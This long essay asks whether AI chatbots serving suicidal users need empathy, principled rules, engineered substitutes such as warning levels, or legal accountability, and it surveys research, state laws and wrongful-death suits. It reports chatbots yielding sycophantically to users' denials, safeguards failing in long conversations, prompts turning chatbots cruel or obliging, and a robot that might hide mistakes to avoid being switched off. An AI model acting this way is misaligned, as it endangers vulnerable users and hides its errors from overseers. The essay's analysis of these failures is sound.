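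Another contributor, Alejandro Rosas, argues that people usually do wrong because of self-interest or loyalty to their own group, and seldom because they don't know the moral rules. A machine built without those temptations could be morally better than a human. This is harder to believe now than it was in 2019, because a sycophantic chatbot has a bias of its own towards whoever is typing, including a person who is asking it to stop worrying.

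The psychologist Paul Bloom made the best-known case against being guided by feeling in *Against Empathy* (2016). He argued against affective empathy, which he compared to a spotlight because it focuses on one person at a time, usually someone attractive, nearby or similar to oneself, and neglects everyone else. He cited an experiment by Daniel Batson and colleagues in which people could move a seriously ill child up a waiting list, ahead of children with stronger claims. Those who had been imagining how the child felt were much more likely to do it. A crisis worker with the same bias might give an hour to a caller who sounds like her sister while a young man with a flat voice waits on another line.

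Instead of empathy, Bloom recommended compassion guided by reasoning. By compassion he meant warmth towards people and a wish for them to do well, without sharing their pain. In the terms used here, he rejected affective empathy as a guide but kept concern. Citing him in favour of a helper with no affect at all therefore goes further than he did.

He came closer to that position in 2024, when he wrote about chatbots with a philosopher and two other psychologists. In their paper, *In praise of empathic AI*, Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues gave ChatGPT prompts modelled on classic empathy experiments. People tend to avoid empathising with strangers, tire of empathising and favour their own ethnic or religious group, but ChatGPT did none of these things. Batson's participants had bent the rules for the person they sympathised with, whereas ChatGPT did not, citing fairness.

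These were informal tests of an early product, and they measured expressions of empathy rather than help. Inzlicht and colleagues were mainly interested in how such expressions make people feel, not in whether the system protects anyone. A chatbot could stay warm through hundreds of messages and still lose track of the danger early on. OpenAI's safeguards have become unreliable in long conversations, even though its models don't get tired. Inzlicht and colleagues also warn that unconditional empathy could encourage harmful behaviour, whereas a counsellor who runs out of patience might at least say something the client doesn't want to hear.

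### A rule for escalation

If principle can replace feeling, someone should be able to write the principle down. Decision theory offers a simple one for escalation. Let *p* be the chance that a person will come to serious harm, *H* the harm that escalating would avert, and *C* the cost of a false alarm. Escalating averts *H* with probability *p* and costs *C* with probability 1 − *p*. A system that follows the rule escalates when

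*pH* > (1 − *p*)*C*.

Suppose, with invented figures, that *p* is 0.02 given the young man's remarks, *H* is 1,000 and *C* is 10. Then *pH* is 20 and (1 − *p*)*C* is 9.8, so the system escalates. It would do so for any *p* above *C*/(*C* + *H*), which is just under 1%. The system would therefore escalate every case like the young man's, even though 98 in every hundred would be false alarms.

None of this requires feeling. Unlike a frightened counsellor, the system gets no relief from deciding that the young man is fine. But small changes to the numbers can reverse the decision.

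| What changes | *pH* | (1 − *p*)*C* | Escalate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 9.8 | Yes |
| Escalating averts half as much harm (*H* = 500) | 10 | 9.8 | Only just |
| A false alarm costs more (*C* = 25) | 20 | 24.5 | No |
| The system believes "I'm fine" (*p* = 0.0045) | 4.5 | 10.0 | No |

Somebody has to choose *H* and *C*, and the arithmetic works equally well if they choose callously. *C* shouldn't be trivial, because a false alarm may bring police to the door of someone who only wanted to talk, and he may never mention such thoughts again. But a company hears more often from users it has annoyed than from those it didn't help when they were at risk, and it could raise *C* for that reason without anyone noticing.

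In their contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, the Andersons say that machines should not act alone where people disagree about what is right. Many people disagree about breaking a confidence, so the system could instead pass the conversation to a human reviewer. If an unnecessary review does 1 unit of harm instead of 10, and a review still averts as much harm, the threshold drops from about 1% to about 0.1%.

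*p* is harder to protect because the person at risk can change it by talking. Suppose that 90% of people who are safe would say "I'm fine" at this point, and that 80% of people in danger would say it too, since many of them hide what they feel. The denial is weak evidence, and by Bayes' theorem it lowers *p* only from 2% to about 1.8%, so the system still escalates. If the system assumes that only 20% of people in danger would say they're fine, *p* falls to 0.45%, as in the last row of the table, and the system does nothing.

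A system with the better estimate can still go wrong if the young man keeps repeating himself. If it treats each "I'm fine" as new evidence of equal strength, the seventh brings *p* below the threshold. But whatever made him say it the first time probably made him say it the other six times, so the repetitions should count as hardly more than one denial. A system trained to go along with its users may not count them that way, and it would then give in to his pleading even though it applied the rule perfectly.

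The rule's location also matters. Engineers can put it in a separate program that scores every message. The user can't stop that program from running, even over hundreds of messages, although what he writes may lower its scores. Alternatively, engineers can train the chatbot to follow the rule or write it into the chatbot's instructions, but the rule then competes with the chatbot's other dispositions, such as obeying the user. A rule in code is much more vulnerable to the person who maintains the code than to the user. In his contribution to Poulsen and colleagues, the roboticist Alan Winfield describes how he and a colleague made an "ethical" robot competitive or aggressive by altering less than one line of its code.

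### When the rules run out

Defenders of feeling say that any rule will eventually meet a case its makers did not foresee. Spivak's computer with the recorded heartbeat was one such case. The escalation rule also doesn't help if the system doesn't recognize a remark as a sign of danger, because then *p* is wrong from the start.

The Andersons reply that their machine learns a general principle from cases on which ethicists agree, rather than working from a list of situations. Ideally, the principle also covers cases that nobody anticipated. They say they have observed this in their own projects, but those were in narrow domains such as eldercare. Language models learn from far more varied material and can respond sensibly to remarks that no programmer thought of. How well this works with people at risk still needs testing.

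A harder version of the objection concerns wrong rules. Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery even though he believes it is wrong to do so. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* argues that someone like Huck can appreciate a moral reason through how it feels to him, without believing that it is a moral reason. The philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who made the example famous in 1974, compared Huck with Heinrich Himmler, who was proud of not letting pity interfere with what he took to be his duty. Himmler would have done less harm if he had trusted his pity more than his principles. The Andersons' preference for principle over emotion seems safe only if the principle is a good one.

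So a helper needs some way to find out that its principle is wrong. Huck's feeling did this for him, but feeling is a poor general check. Bloom's spotlight shows how badly it can distribute help, and plenty of people in Huck's town presumably felt sorry for the slave-owner. Huck's feeling responded to Jim himself, his kindness and his wish to be free. A system that gave weight to how a person was faring, and not only to whether it had followed its rule, could notice when the two conflicted and pass the case to someone else. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar hold that valuing others is not just a matter of having warm feelings about them. If they are right, such a system would not need the feelings. It would still need more than the escalation rule, because that rule doesn't allow for the possibility that it is itself mistaken.

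### Whose motive it is

Another objection is that a machine that helps on principle has no motive of its own. Winfield thinks an act is ethical because of the intention behind it. Robots have no intentions, he says, but their designers do, and an ethical robot carries out its designers' good intentions. On this view, if a chatbot protects the young man, its designers are the ones helping him.

Howells-Whitaker and Lazar answer the related objection that an AI system's values can't be its own because training put them there. Families and schools put values into people too, and we usually still consider a nurse's kindness her own, even if she learned it from her mother. They argue that values are someone's own if she can reflect on them and revise them, and they see no reason why an AI system could not do this.

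That is a good reply about where values come from, but a nurse's mother can't change the nurse's values overnight. If a clinic told its counsellors to stop asking about suicide because the question upset clients, some would refuse and others would quietly go on asking. A company that made the same decision could retrain its chatbot, and every copy might stop asking the next day.

If the chatbot asks the young man a second time and puts him in touch with his sister, he is as safe as if a person had done it, even if he doesn't know whose motive was behind the help. But if the motive is the developer's, the help is only as reliable as the developer's commitment to it, and the developer also wants users to come back and costs to stay low. Letting the chatbot revise its values wouldn't easily fix this, because a chatbot that could reject a bad instruction from its developer could also reject a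 good one.

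## The case for building working substitutes for concern and guilt

Some engineers and neuroscientists agree with the defenders of feeling that knowing about a danger does not by itself move a helper, and that human feeling has effects on helpers that rules do not. But they think builders can produce the same effects by other means. If guilt makes a counsellor more careful after a mistake, then a mechanism that does the same for a machine is a functional substitute for guilt, whether or not the machine feels anything.

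How well a substitute works depends on which feeling its builders copy. Guilt comes only after somebody has done wrong, and fear for oneself may not lead to helping anybody else.

### A guilt variable

Arkin and Ulam (2009), in *An ethical adaptor*, gave a simulated armed robot a number that stands for guilt. A separate program, the ethical governor, checks each attack against the laws of war before the robot carries it out. The adaptor deals with attacks that passed this check but still did more harm than the robot had estimated.

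Arkin, Ulam and Wagner (2016), in *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, describe the steps. Before firing, the robot estimates how much unintended damage the weapon will do. Afterwards it makes a second estimate from its sensors and from reports by people on the ground. If the second figure exceeds the first by more than a fixed margin, the guilt number goes up. Criticism from a human operator also raises it. The size of the increase is

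guilt = *a*(*β* − *θ*).

Here *β* is a weighted sum of the harms, *θ* is a threshold fixed for each robot, and *a* is a factor that gets smaller as the mission gets more important. The formula comes from a psychological model of how likely a given person is to feel guilty in a given situation.

In one simulation, an unmanned helicopter bombs an enemy unit after estimating that it will harm no civilians. Two civilians die, and the blast badly damages a building. The designers set weights of 1 for each civilian death, 50 for deaths beyond what the target's importance justified, and 25 for excess damage to buildings, and they set the multiplier *a* to 0.75. Guilt rises by 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75. That is above the limit for bombs, so the adaptor disables them. The helicopter attacks its next target with missiles and again kills more civilians than it estimated. Guilt reaches its maximum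 of 100, and the adaptor disables every weapon, although the helicopter can still fly reconnaissance.

Nothing the robot does can lower its guilt value during the mission. The weapons stay off until people have reviewed what happened, unless an operator overrides the adaptor and accepts responsibility. The value is modeled on guilt rather than shame because it responds to particular acts, though Arkin and colleagues say that the robot does not feel guilty. The value is meant to ensure that a bad outcome changes what the robot can do next.

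They also say that they chose the weights arbitrarily, to show that the mechanism works. The weights would be unsuitable for real use, because in this example the two deaths in themselves added 1.5 points and the building added 18.75. On a more important mission *a* would be 0.5, and the same attack would have produced a third less guilt. Whoever sets these numbers decides how much guilt the robot registers, much as whoever sets how heavily a false alarm counts decides when an escalation rule applies.

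The adaptor also reproduces only part of what guilt does. A counsellor who realises that she forgot to ask about suicide becomes more careful, but she also rings her client to ask. The adaptor makes the robot more restrained without making it try to repair the harm. Its designers planned for the review to turn the robot's guilt into new prohibitions for later missions, but they had not built that part.

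### A warning level for counselling

Arkin and Ulam believed their method would extend to eldercare, and perhaps to compassion and empathy. Using it for counselling would take at least two changes.

The first change is to when the number rises. If it rises only after a person has been harmed, it is too late to prevent that harm, so it has to rise at signs of danger instead. It then works more like worry than guilt. The second change is that a rising number should require the chatbot to do some things as well as stop it from doing others. Restrictions alone can make a weapon safe, because a weapon that does nothing is safe, but a chatbot that stops answering may leave someone alone at the worst moment.

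Suppose the young man with the flat voice is typing to a chatbot. A separate program reads each message and adds points for signs of danger. The points and limits in this example are invented.

| What he writes | Points | Level | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| He has cancelled two appointments | 10 | 10 | Nothing |
| His family would manage better without him | 30 | 40 | The chatbot must ask directly about suicide and can no longer play a character |
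| "Forget it, I'm fine" | 0 | 40 | Nothing, so it still has to ask |
| He wants it to keep this from everyone | 15 | 55 | It can no longer promise secrecy or write letters in his name |
| He asks for help with a goodbye letter | 50 | 105 | It sets other tasks aside, keeps talking with him about his safety, and passes the conversation to a human reviewer |

His denial doesn't change the level. Even seven denials would leave it at 40, though they could defeat the escalation rule. The chatbot has already lost the ability to write the letter by the time he asks for it, so a third request is no more likely to succeed than the first. A level like this might have stopped Harry from writing Rottenberg's note if the program had recognised the earlier signs.

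A number that only goes up will eventually get high even for people in no danger. This is a bigger problem for chatbots than for military missions, because people use chatbots for months and a mission is soon over. If someone in no danger made a grim joke worth 5 points each week, their total would reach 40 after eight weeks, and the chatbot would then have to ask about suicide, even while helping them with a cover letter.

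The robot's designers dealt with this by having people review the case and reset the number. That is much harder with hundreds of millions of users. At five minutes each, reviewing the conversations of 1.5 million people a week would take 125,000 hours, or full-time work for more than 3,000 reviewers, before counting any false alarms. It would take less work to let the number fall with time, for example by half every two weeks, so that the young man could get the chatbot's abilities back by waiting but not by anything he said.

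The user might also learn to say less. If the chatbot withdraws its ordinary help after he makes an honest remark about his family, he may keep the next one to himself or open an account with another company. Counsellors face the same problem, since clients know that some disclosures have consequences. This is a reason to design the early limits so that the chatbot mostly asks more questions and withholds little help.

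A true guilt variable would be harder to build for a chatbot than this warning level. Someone on the ground counted the damage the robot did, so the robot could compare that count with the damage it had expected. When a user stops writing, a chatbot usually gets no information about whether he is well. In *Artificial Emotion*, a survey of attempts to give machines emotion-like states, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) similarly object that training on human ratings teaches models which comforting phrases raters like, but not whether the comfort helped anyone.

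### Machines with something to lose

The robot is no worse off after losing its weapons, but the neuroscientists Kingson Man and Antonio Damasio want to build machines for which things can go badly. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines* (Man and Damasio, 2019), they ask whose goals an intelligent machine pursues. A living thing has at least one goal of its own, which is to keep its body in the narrow range of conditions where it can survive. Biologists call this homeostasis. On Damasio's account, an organism with a mind registers the state of its body through feelings, which guide how it responds.

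Man and Damasio propose giving robots bodies that can be harmed. As Science News' *A will to survive might take AI to the next level* explains, a robot made of soft material full of sensors could detect a cut in its skin and start a repair. It might also learn new ways to protect itself that nobody had programmed. The design is based on the human motive of concern for oneself. Spivak could not specify the part that would make a machine want anything, and Man and Damasio suggest that having a body to look after could fill that role.

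Engineers have built small versions of these substitutes. Li and colleagues describe humanoid robots with battery sensors that moved less, and more cautiously, as their power ran down, although nobody had programmed them to be anxious. This behavior makes sense for preserving a battery, but a crisis worker who saved her energy in the same way would be less useful to her callers.

The body can also be virtual. *Inferring Affective Consciousness in an Artificial Agent* (Solms, Grimbly and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that has to meet three competing needs in a very simple simulated world. It has to infer its own condition from limited signals, work out which need is most pressing, and pick a plan, which it changes as it becomes more or less confident that it will survive. The researchers contrast this with chatbots, saying that "LLMs lack existential stakes". A wrong answer does not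 endanger a language model, whereas the agent becomes less likely to survive when it misjudges its needs.

Solms and colleagues think such a system could have feelings. Many researchers would disagree, but two features of the design could be useful even in a helper that felt nothing.

An animal's needs are separate, so meeting one does not make up for failing to meet another. An animal in a burning building may be both overheating and suffocating, and cooling down will not give it air. Chatbot training commonly gives each reply a single score, so warmth and fluency can make up for a missed danger. A system that treated the user's safety as a separate need could not trade it for the user's satisfaction.

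The other is that the agent acts to reduce its own uncertainty. A chatbot built this way, with the young man's safety as one of its needs, would have a reason to keep asking while it was unsure about him, without needing a rule telling it when to ask.

However, the researchers also explain how to fool their agent. They predict, but have not tested, that it would keep returning to a place where it received signals that used to come with relief, even after the relief had stopped. Animals similarly return to places where they were given cocaine. The agent would give up only when its unmet need grew strong enough to override the signals. A person at risk who says "I'm fine" is sending a chatbot a signal of this kind, and a chatbot that trusted it until the danger was unmistakable might act too late.

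### From self-care to care for others

None of this gives a machine a reason to help anyone else. A robot that wants to survive might look after the people who maintain it, but that gives it no reason to care about a stranger who is thinking of killing himself. It might even have a reason to hide its mistakes if admitting them could get it switched off, like the counsellor who is too ashamed to tell her supervisor about her own.

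Science News quotes Man and Damasio's two rules for robots, "Feel good" and "Feel empathy", and their claim that a feeling robot becomes ethical through "an obligatory link between its feelings and those of others". In *Preventing antisocial robots* (2023), Christov-Moore, Reggente and colleagues, including Man and Damasio, argue that work on artificial empathy has concentrated on recognising emotions and performing sympathy. They think this encourages sociopathic behaviour, and that a safe machine must be vulnerable and fully empathic. Damasio told Crable, in *Can we prevent AI from acting like a sociopath?*, that an empathic AI must plan "as if harm and benefit to others are occurring to itself".

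Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested the link in simulation. One agent has food and can eat it or pass it on, and a second agent can only wait. At each step, an agent with high energy has a one in ten chance of dropping to low energy, and it stays there until it eats. The first agent learns by trial and error, and earns a reward whenever its "drive", a measure of how far it is from its ideal state, goes down. In some runs the researchers let it see the other agent's energy. In others they added half of the other agent's drive to its own:

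*D* = *D*(own) + 0.5 × *D*(partner).

Seeing that its partner was hungry made almost no difference to the first agent, which rarely shared food. When the two agents' drives were coupled, it learned to share and kept both of them going. If the drives were coupled but it could not see the partner's energy, it passed food far too often, as a precaution. It passed food when the partner most needed it only if it had both the coupling and the information. In a human helper, the coupling would correspond roughly to being moved by the other's need, and the information to noticing it.

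*Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation* (Sanyal, 2026) found the same pattern in a much smaller program whose workings could be inspected completely. In one test, the agent with the food had 0.55 units of energy and its partner had 0.20. The agent gave the food away only when its partner's distress counted at least 0.91 times as much as its own. Giving left it with 0.54 units instead of 0.79. In a longer task, the agent carried food down a corridor to its partner, but stopped when Sanyal cut the link to the partner's distress or fed it a false signal about the partner. When he made staying alive take more energy, the partner wasn't rescued at any link strength he tried. Strengthening the link didn't make up for lacking the means to help, and the same is true of a chatbot that can't contact anyone.

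These results are less surprising than they sound, because the agents choose whatever improves their own condition. Information about someone else can't affect their choices until the programmer makes it part of that condition, as Sanyal says about his negative result. The programs illustrate Hume's point, but they don't show that the link between someone else's condition and the agent's own has to be a feeling.

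It also doesn't show that the machine needs a self to protect. In Yoshida and Man's formula, the reward for reducing *D* is a reward for reducing one's own drive plus half as much for reducing the partner's. An engineer could delete the first term and keep the second. The agent would then have only its partner to look after, and would never have to choose between the partner's hunger and its own. Sanyal stresses that his agent has no separate goal of helping its partner, but he did not compare it with one that does. Without that comparison, the simulations give no reason to think that concern built on self-preservation is more dependable than concern built directly.

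The coupled agents also had an easier task than a counsellor, because they could not look away from their partner's distress. In further experiments, Yoshida and Man had the first agent learn how its own expressions matched its states, then use this to infer its partner's condition from the partner's expression. This works because both agents express hunger in exactly the same way and a simulated partner can't pretend to be full. The young man can hide his despair, and a chatbot has no experience of doing so that would help it recognise what he is doing.

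### Training a caring character

Current assistants get whatever concern they have from training. Of these designs, only this one already reaches large numbers of people at risk. It copies concern as a disposition, without starting from a machine that protects itself.

Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, compares training methods by the relationship each sets up between person and machine. In the oldest, a person specifies what earns points, and the machine often earns them without doing what the person meant. In a later method, the machine watches people, infers their goals and helps achieve them. Christian thinks this comes closer to care, since a carer takes on the other person's goals. But if the machine sees someone reach for a cup of coffee, its goal should be for that person to have the coffee, not to have it itself.

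Even if an AI system has the right point of view, adopting a person's goals can be disastrous when that person wants to die. Christian observes that care often means refusing what someone asks for, and he wonders what score could teach a machine to do that. He writes that training on human ratings produces the reply a focus group would like best.

Character training tries to train a model to fit a description of good character rather than to produce replies that people like. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, described its version in 2024. The company wrote a list of traits and had the model invent messages that would bring them out. The model then wrote several replies to each message and ranked them by how well they fitted the traits, and Anthropic used the rankings for further training. The rankings do not directly depend on whether users like a reply, which should reduce one source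 of sycophancy. But the model is ranking its own replies, so any misunderstanding it has of "caring" will also affect the rankings.

In January 2026 Anthropic published a constitution for Claude, a long description of the character it wants Claude to have. Anthropic also uses the document to produce and grade training material. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to help people out of care for their long-term wellbeing, and not only their immediate wants. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude may give it while showing that it wants the person to have other support too. Businesses that build products on Claude can limit what it discusses, but Claude should still point users to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk.

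Anthropic's constitution for Claude generally favours judgment over rules, partly because training on a narrow rule could affect how Claude sees itself. If Claude were trained always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did the person no good, Anthropic fears it might learn that it is the sort of system that cares more about covering itself than about the person it is talking to. The constitution also includes something like guilt. It says Claude should own its mistakes and care about their consequences, but without excessive anxiety or self-punishment, which is what a supervisor might expect of a counsellor.

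A constitution shows what a company is aiming for. Researchers have to take measurements inside the models to find out whether training produces a state that works like concern, and test the models' behaviour to find out whether that state protects anyone. There is some evidence on whether a trained character lasts. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya and colleagues trained three openly available models to have various characters, one of them deeply caring. The trained characters held up better against prompts meant to break them than the same characters did when the models had only written instructions.

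Results from Roshni Lulla, a psychology researcher at the University of Southern California, are less encouraging. She told Crable that a little prompting could make released chatbots behave like sociopaths, while strongly kind prompts left them "kind of neutral". The chatbots may already have been about as kind as prompting could make them. But if a few lines of text can replace a caring character with a cruel one, they can also replace it with an obliging one, such as a therapist named Harry.

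Christov-Moore and colleagues would probably call a trained character another performance, since nothing happens to the model if the user dies. That makes the character less reliable only if the model drops it when the user pushes back. A warning level kept outside the model could help, because its limits stay in place even if the model drops the character. The character can help the model find the right words for a frightened person, which the warning level's count of danger signs cannot do.

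### If the substitute were felt

Solms and colleagues write that when their agent comes closer to ceasing to exist, it registers this as "distressing feelings". If they are right, their method produces suffering by design, because the distress makes the agent act. Engineers have to take this possibility more seriously the more closely they copy human worry.

If a chatbot felt even mild distress in every conversation with a person at risk, it could feel distress well over a million times a week. Crisis workers also suffer for their callers, but they chose the work, they go home at the end of a shift, and they can resign. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger argued in 2021 for a ban until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks creating it, largely because nobody knows how much suffering it might cause.

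The suffering might be worth it if it saved lives and nothing else would work, but none of the experiments shows that the distress has to be felt. Sanyal doesn't claim that his agent feels anything, yet it carries food to its partner. Chalmers's Vulcans, if such beings are possible, would be motivated to help without suffering. It makes sense to start with the mechanisms that are least likely to be felt, such as a warning level that only adds up points, and to consider riskier ones only if those fail.

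Designers who think that only felt concern would protect people want a helper that suffers when it fails, and they would have to justify making one. Some people who already feel like a burden would also probably stop confiding in a chatbot if they learned that it could be hurt. Rottenberg may have told the chatbot Harry what she kept from her family partly because she could not hurt it.

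## The case that accountability matters more than feeling

A counsellor has a licence, a supervisor, a code of ethics and an insurer, and her duties under these arrangements are the same whether she feels numb or frightened for a client in danger. On the accountability view, these arrangements protect clients more than her sympathy or principles do. People who hold this view worry more that nobody has to answer for what a chatbot does than that it feels nothing.

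In a post for BACP, the British Association for Counselling and Psychotherapy, a trainee counsellor describes asking OpenAI whether it accepts a duty of care towards people who come to ChatGPT in crisis. The trainee objects that AI can sound caring but "carries no responsibility" if it makes things worse. In *Does your therapy bot really care about you?*, Novakovic (2025) explains that a psychologist has a legal duty, called a fiduciary duty, to act in her patient's best interests because he is vulnerable and has to trust her. In Australia she answers for it to the Psychology Board, but it is much less clear who answers for a therapy bot.

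Tavory (2024), in *Regulating AI in Mental Health*, quotes a message in which a support bot told a user it would keep helping her only in a paid version. A therapist who dropped a client like this could face a complaint for abandonment. Tavory thinks developers who work in mental health should have duties similar to a therapist's, including making sure the product can give proper care for as long as people use it.

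### How a counsellor comes to break a confidence

The duty to protect is a professional's obligation to act when someone is in serious danger, even if that means breaking confidentiality. Its best-known legal source is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*, which the California Supreme Court decided in 1976. In 1969 a student named Prosenjit Poddar told a university psychologist that he meant to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. The psychologist asked the campus police to detain Poddar, but they questioned him, thought he seemed rational and let him go. The psychologist's superior then told the staff to take no further action. Nobody warned Tarasoff or her parents, and two months later Poddar killed her.

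The court held that therapists who conclude that a patient is a serious danger to someone else must use reasonable care to protect the intended victim. Depending on the case, that might mean warning the victim, calling the police or doing something else. The duty also applies to therapists who missed a danger they should have seen by the standards of their profession, so they can't escape it by not paying attention.

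The law treats danger to the patient differently from danger to others. In *Bellah v. Greenson* (1978), a California appeal court refused to extend *Tarasoff* to a psychiatrist who had not warned a young woman's parents before she killed herself. Therapists must still take reasonable care of suicidal patients, and their professional codes let them break confidentiality to do so. The American Counseling Association's 2014 code lifts confidentiality when disclosure is necessary to protect a client from serious and foreseeable harm. The American Psychological Association's code, as amended in 2016, allows disclosure without consent for the same purpose where the law permits it.

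Suppose the young man with the flat voice has a counsellor who follows such a code. At their first meeting she tells him that she will keep what he says private unless she thinks someone is in serious danger. Weeks later he says that his family would manage better without him. She asks whether he is thinking about suicide. When he admits that he is, she asks whether he has a plan and how soon he might act on it. Together they write a safety plan that lists his warning signs, what calms him and whom he can call. She records all this in her notes and rings her supervisor the same day.

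If the danger looks serious, she asks his permission to call his sister. If he refuses, and she and her supervisor think he may act before the next appointment, she calls anyway. She tells the sister only what the sister needs to know to keep him safe, and she tells him that she called.

Other people can later find out what a therapist did at each step of a session. If she let the session end when her client said "I'm fine", her notes will have a gap. Her supervisor may ask about it, the licensing board may suspend her, and the client's family may sue.

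### Shame and the fear of sanction

Most counsellors never face a licensing board, so sanctions work largely because counsellors anticipate them, and part of what they anticipate is shame. A counsellor who is burnt out and no longer minds much how the young man is doing may still dread having a colleague read her file. She asks the question because she doesn't want to be the sort of counsellor who forgot to ask. Accountability can in this way protect a client even when the counsellor's only remaining concern is for herself.

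But accountability among human beings also relies on feelings, such as dread and shame, though mostly on ones that are more dependable than sympathy for a stranger. Even these may not be necessary. One of Chalmers's Vulcans could follow the code simply because it preferred to keep its job. Sanctions require a helper who can foresee losing something and would rather keep it.

Shame also leads people to hide what they are ashamed of. The criminologist John Braithwaite argued in *Crime, Shame and Reintegration* (1989) that shaming reduces wrongdoing when the community then takes the person back, and can increase it when the community casts them out. A counsellor who expects her supervisor to help her correct an omission will probably report it, but if she expects to lose her job, she may change her notes to hide it.

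Fear of sanction can also lead helpers to protect themselves instead of the client. For years many clinicians asked suicidal clients to sign a promise not to harm themselves. Researchers found no good evidence that these contracts prevented suicide, and critics suspected that clinicians used them mainly to ease their worries about blame.

### Who can be punished for what a chatbot does

In *The Technology of Outrage*, a paper about biased algorithms, Bridewell, Bello and Bringsjord (2024) point out that conscience motivates people as well as guiding them. People think longer about a decision when others may judge them for it. The researchers think that handing such decisions to a machine without experiences "seems like cheating", partly because its operators can then avoid guilt by putting the moral burden on it. They adapt an old remark that corporations have no body to punish and no soul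 to condemn.

When a licensing board strikes off a therapist, it keeps her away from clients and gives other therapists a reason to be careful. A company can also keep a chatbot away from users, as OpenAI did in February 2026 when it withdrew GPT-4o, a model that critics had called overly agreeable, from ChatGPT. But the threat of withdrawal had not made GPT-4o careful, and there is no sign that its withdrawal made other models more careful. If a user shames a chatbot, it will apologise at once, but it will behave the same way with the next user unless someone retrains it. Nobody can sue a chatbot either, because it owns nothing and is not a legal person.

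A chatbot's maker has money, a reputation and employees who can feel ashamed. So the accountability view, applied to chatbots, depends on whether the law puts pressure on companies and whether that pressure changes what happens when someone like the young man is typing to a chatbot.

### What three states require

California and New York require companies to refer users in danger to crisis services, while Illinois allows only licensed people to provide therapy.

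California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025), usually called SB 243, applies to companion chatbots, which are systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over time. *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025) has similar rules for "AI companions", which took effect in November 2025. Illinois enacted the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* in the same year. The table gives the main provisions of each law as enacted.

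| State | Main requirement | Who enforces it | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Have a protocol on suicide and self-harm, and refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service | People injured by a violation, who may sue | Actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater |
| New York | Make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts, and refer the user to a crisis service | The attorney general | Up to $15,000 a day |
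| Illinois | Let only licensed professionals provide therapy | The state's licensing department | Up to $10,000 per violation |

None of the three requires a company to tell anyone but the user about the danger. A chatbot that gave the young man a crisis number and then went back to his cover letter would meet the referral requirement in California and New York, though a counsellor who did only that would have failed in her duty.

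From July 2027, companies in California must also report each year how often they showed users a crisis referral. A company can raise this figure by showing the referral more often, and the figure doesn't show whether anyone called.

New York's law counts a system as an AI companion only if, among other things, it asks users unprompted questions about their emotions. A company might therefore escape the law by making its chatbot ask less about how people feel, although a counsellor is supposed to ask. The law also exempts systems designed and marketed mainly for research or technical help, and the maker of a general-purpose assistant could argue that this covers its product.

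Illinois law comes closest to the accountability view. A licensed therapist may use AI for tasks such as keeping records, but she remains fully responsible for what it produces. She may not let it communicate therapeutically with her clients, which under the Act includes offering empathy. She also may not let it detect emotions or mental states, which seems to rule out a program that looks for signs of despair in messages between sessions.

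The Act has an exception for self-help materials that don't claim to offer therapy. It is unclear whether a general chatbot offers therapy when a user tells it to play a therapist, as Rottenberg did.

### Where the lawsuits stand

Moen (2026) reports in *ai chatbot lawsuits*, a survey published by an app company, that as of late October no court had found a chatbot company liable for a death or injury. The one substantive ruling it lists came in May 2025, in a suit Megan Garcia brought against Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. A federal judge in Florida let most of her claims go forward and declined to hold at that stage that the chatbot's output was protected speech. Character.AI later settled this and other cases, so no jury decided whether it was at fault. According to Moen, the company has since entered bankruptcy proceedings, which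 would make it a poor target for further sanctions.

Many of the suits over ChatGPT are in San Francisco. MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026) reports that a judge agreed in February to coordinate 12 of them. MLex calls all 12 wrongful-death suits, but the plaintiffs' motion, as relayed in The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), discusses eight cases and lists the deaths of five people, aged 16 to 48. The court was still approving the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

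More suits followed in October. One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. According to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), his parents allege that he asked ChatGPT directly about ending his life 23 days before he died. They allege that it alerted neither them nor the authorities, though his mother says she was asleep in the same house.

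Also in October, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, as Florida had in June. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) explains that the main charge is that OpenAI made unfounded claims about safety. A company could partly answer this charge by claiming less, without doing more to protect anyone. However, the suits also describe harms such as encouraging suicide or failing to discourage it.

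OpenAI denies that it is liable. Thubron reports in *OpenAI blames teen's suicide on his "misuse" of ChatGPT* that the company blamed the death of Adam Raine, the 16-year-old among the five, on his misuse of ChatGPT. It argued that its terms forbid users to ask about suicide. A therapist could hardly use this defence, since much of what suicidal clients need from her is to talk about suicide.

The closest parallel to *Tarasoff* is a group of suits over a mass shooting at Florida State University in 2025. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn (Curley, 2026, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). *Tarasoff* rested on the special relationship between a therapist and a patient, and OpenAI has never agreed to act as a therapist. In late November it was still asking the court to dismiss the claims (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *OpenAI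 Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*).

### Whether pressure on the company reaches the conversation

Economists have a simple account of how liability should work. In 1947 the American judge Learned Hand wrote that someone is careless if a precaution would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent:

*B* < *PL*,

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of harm without it, and *L* the size of the loss.

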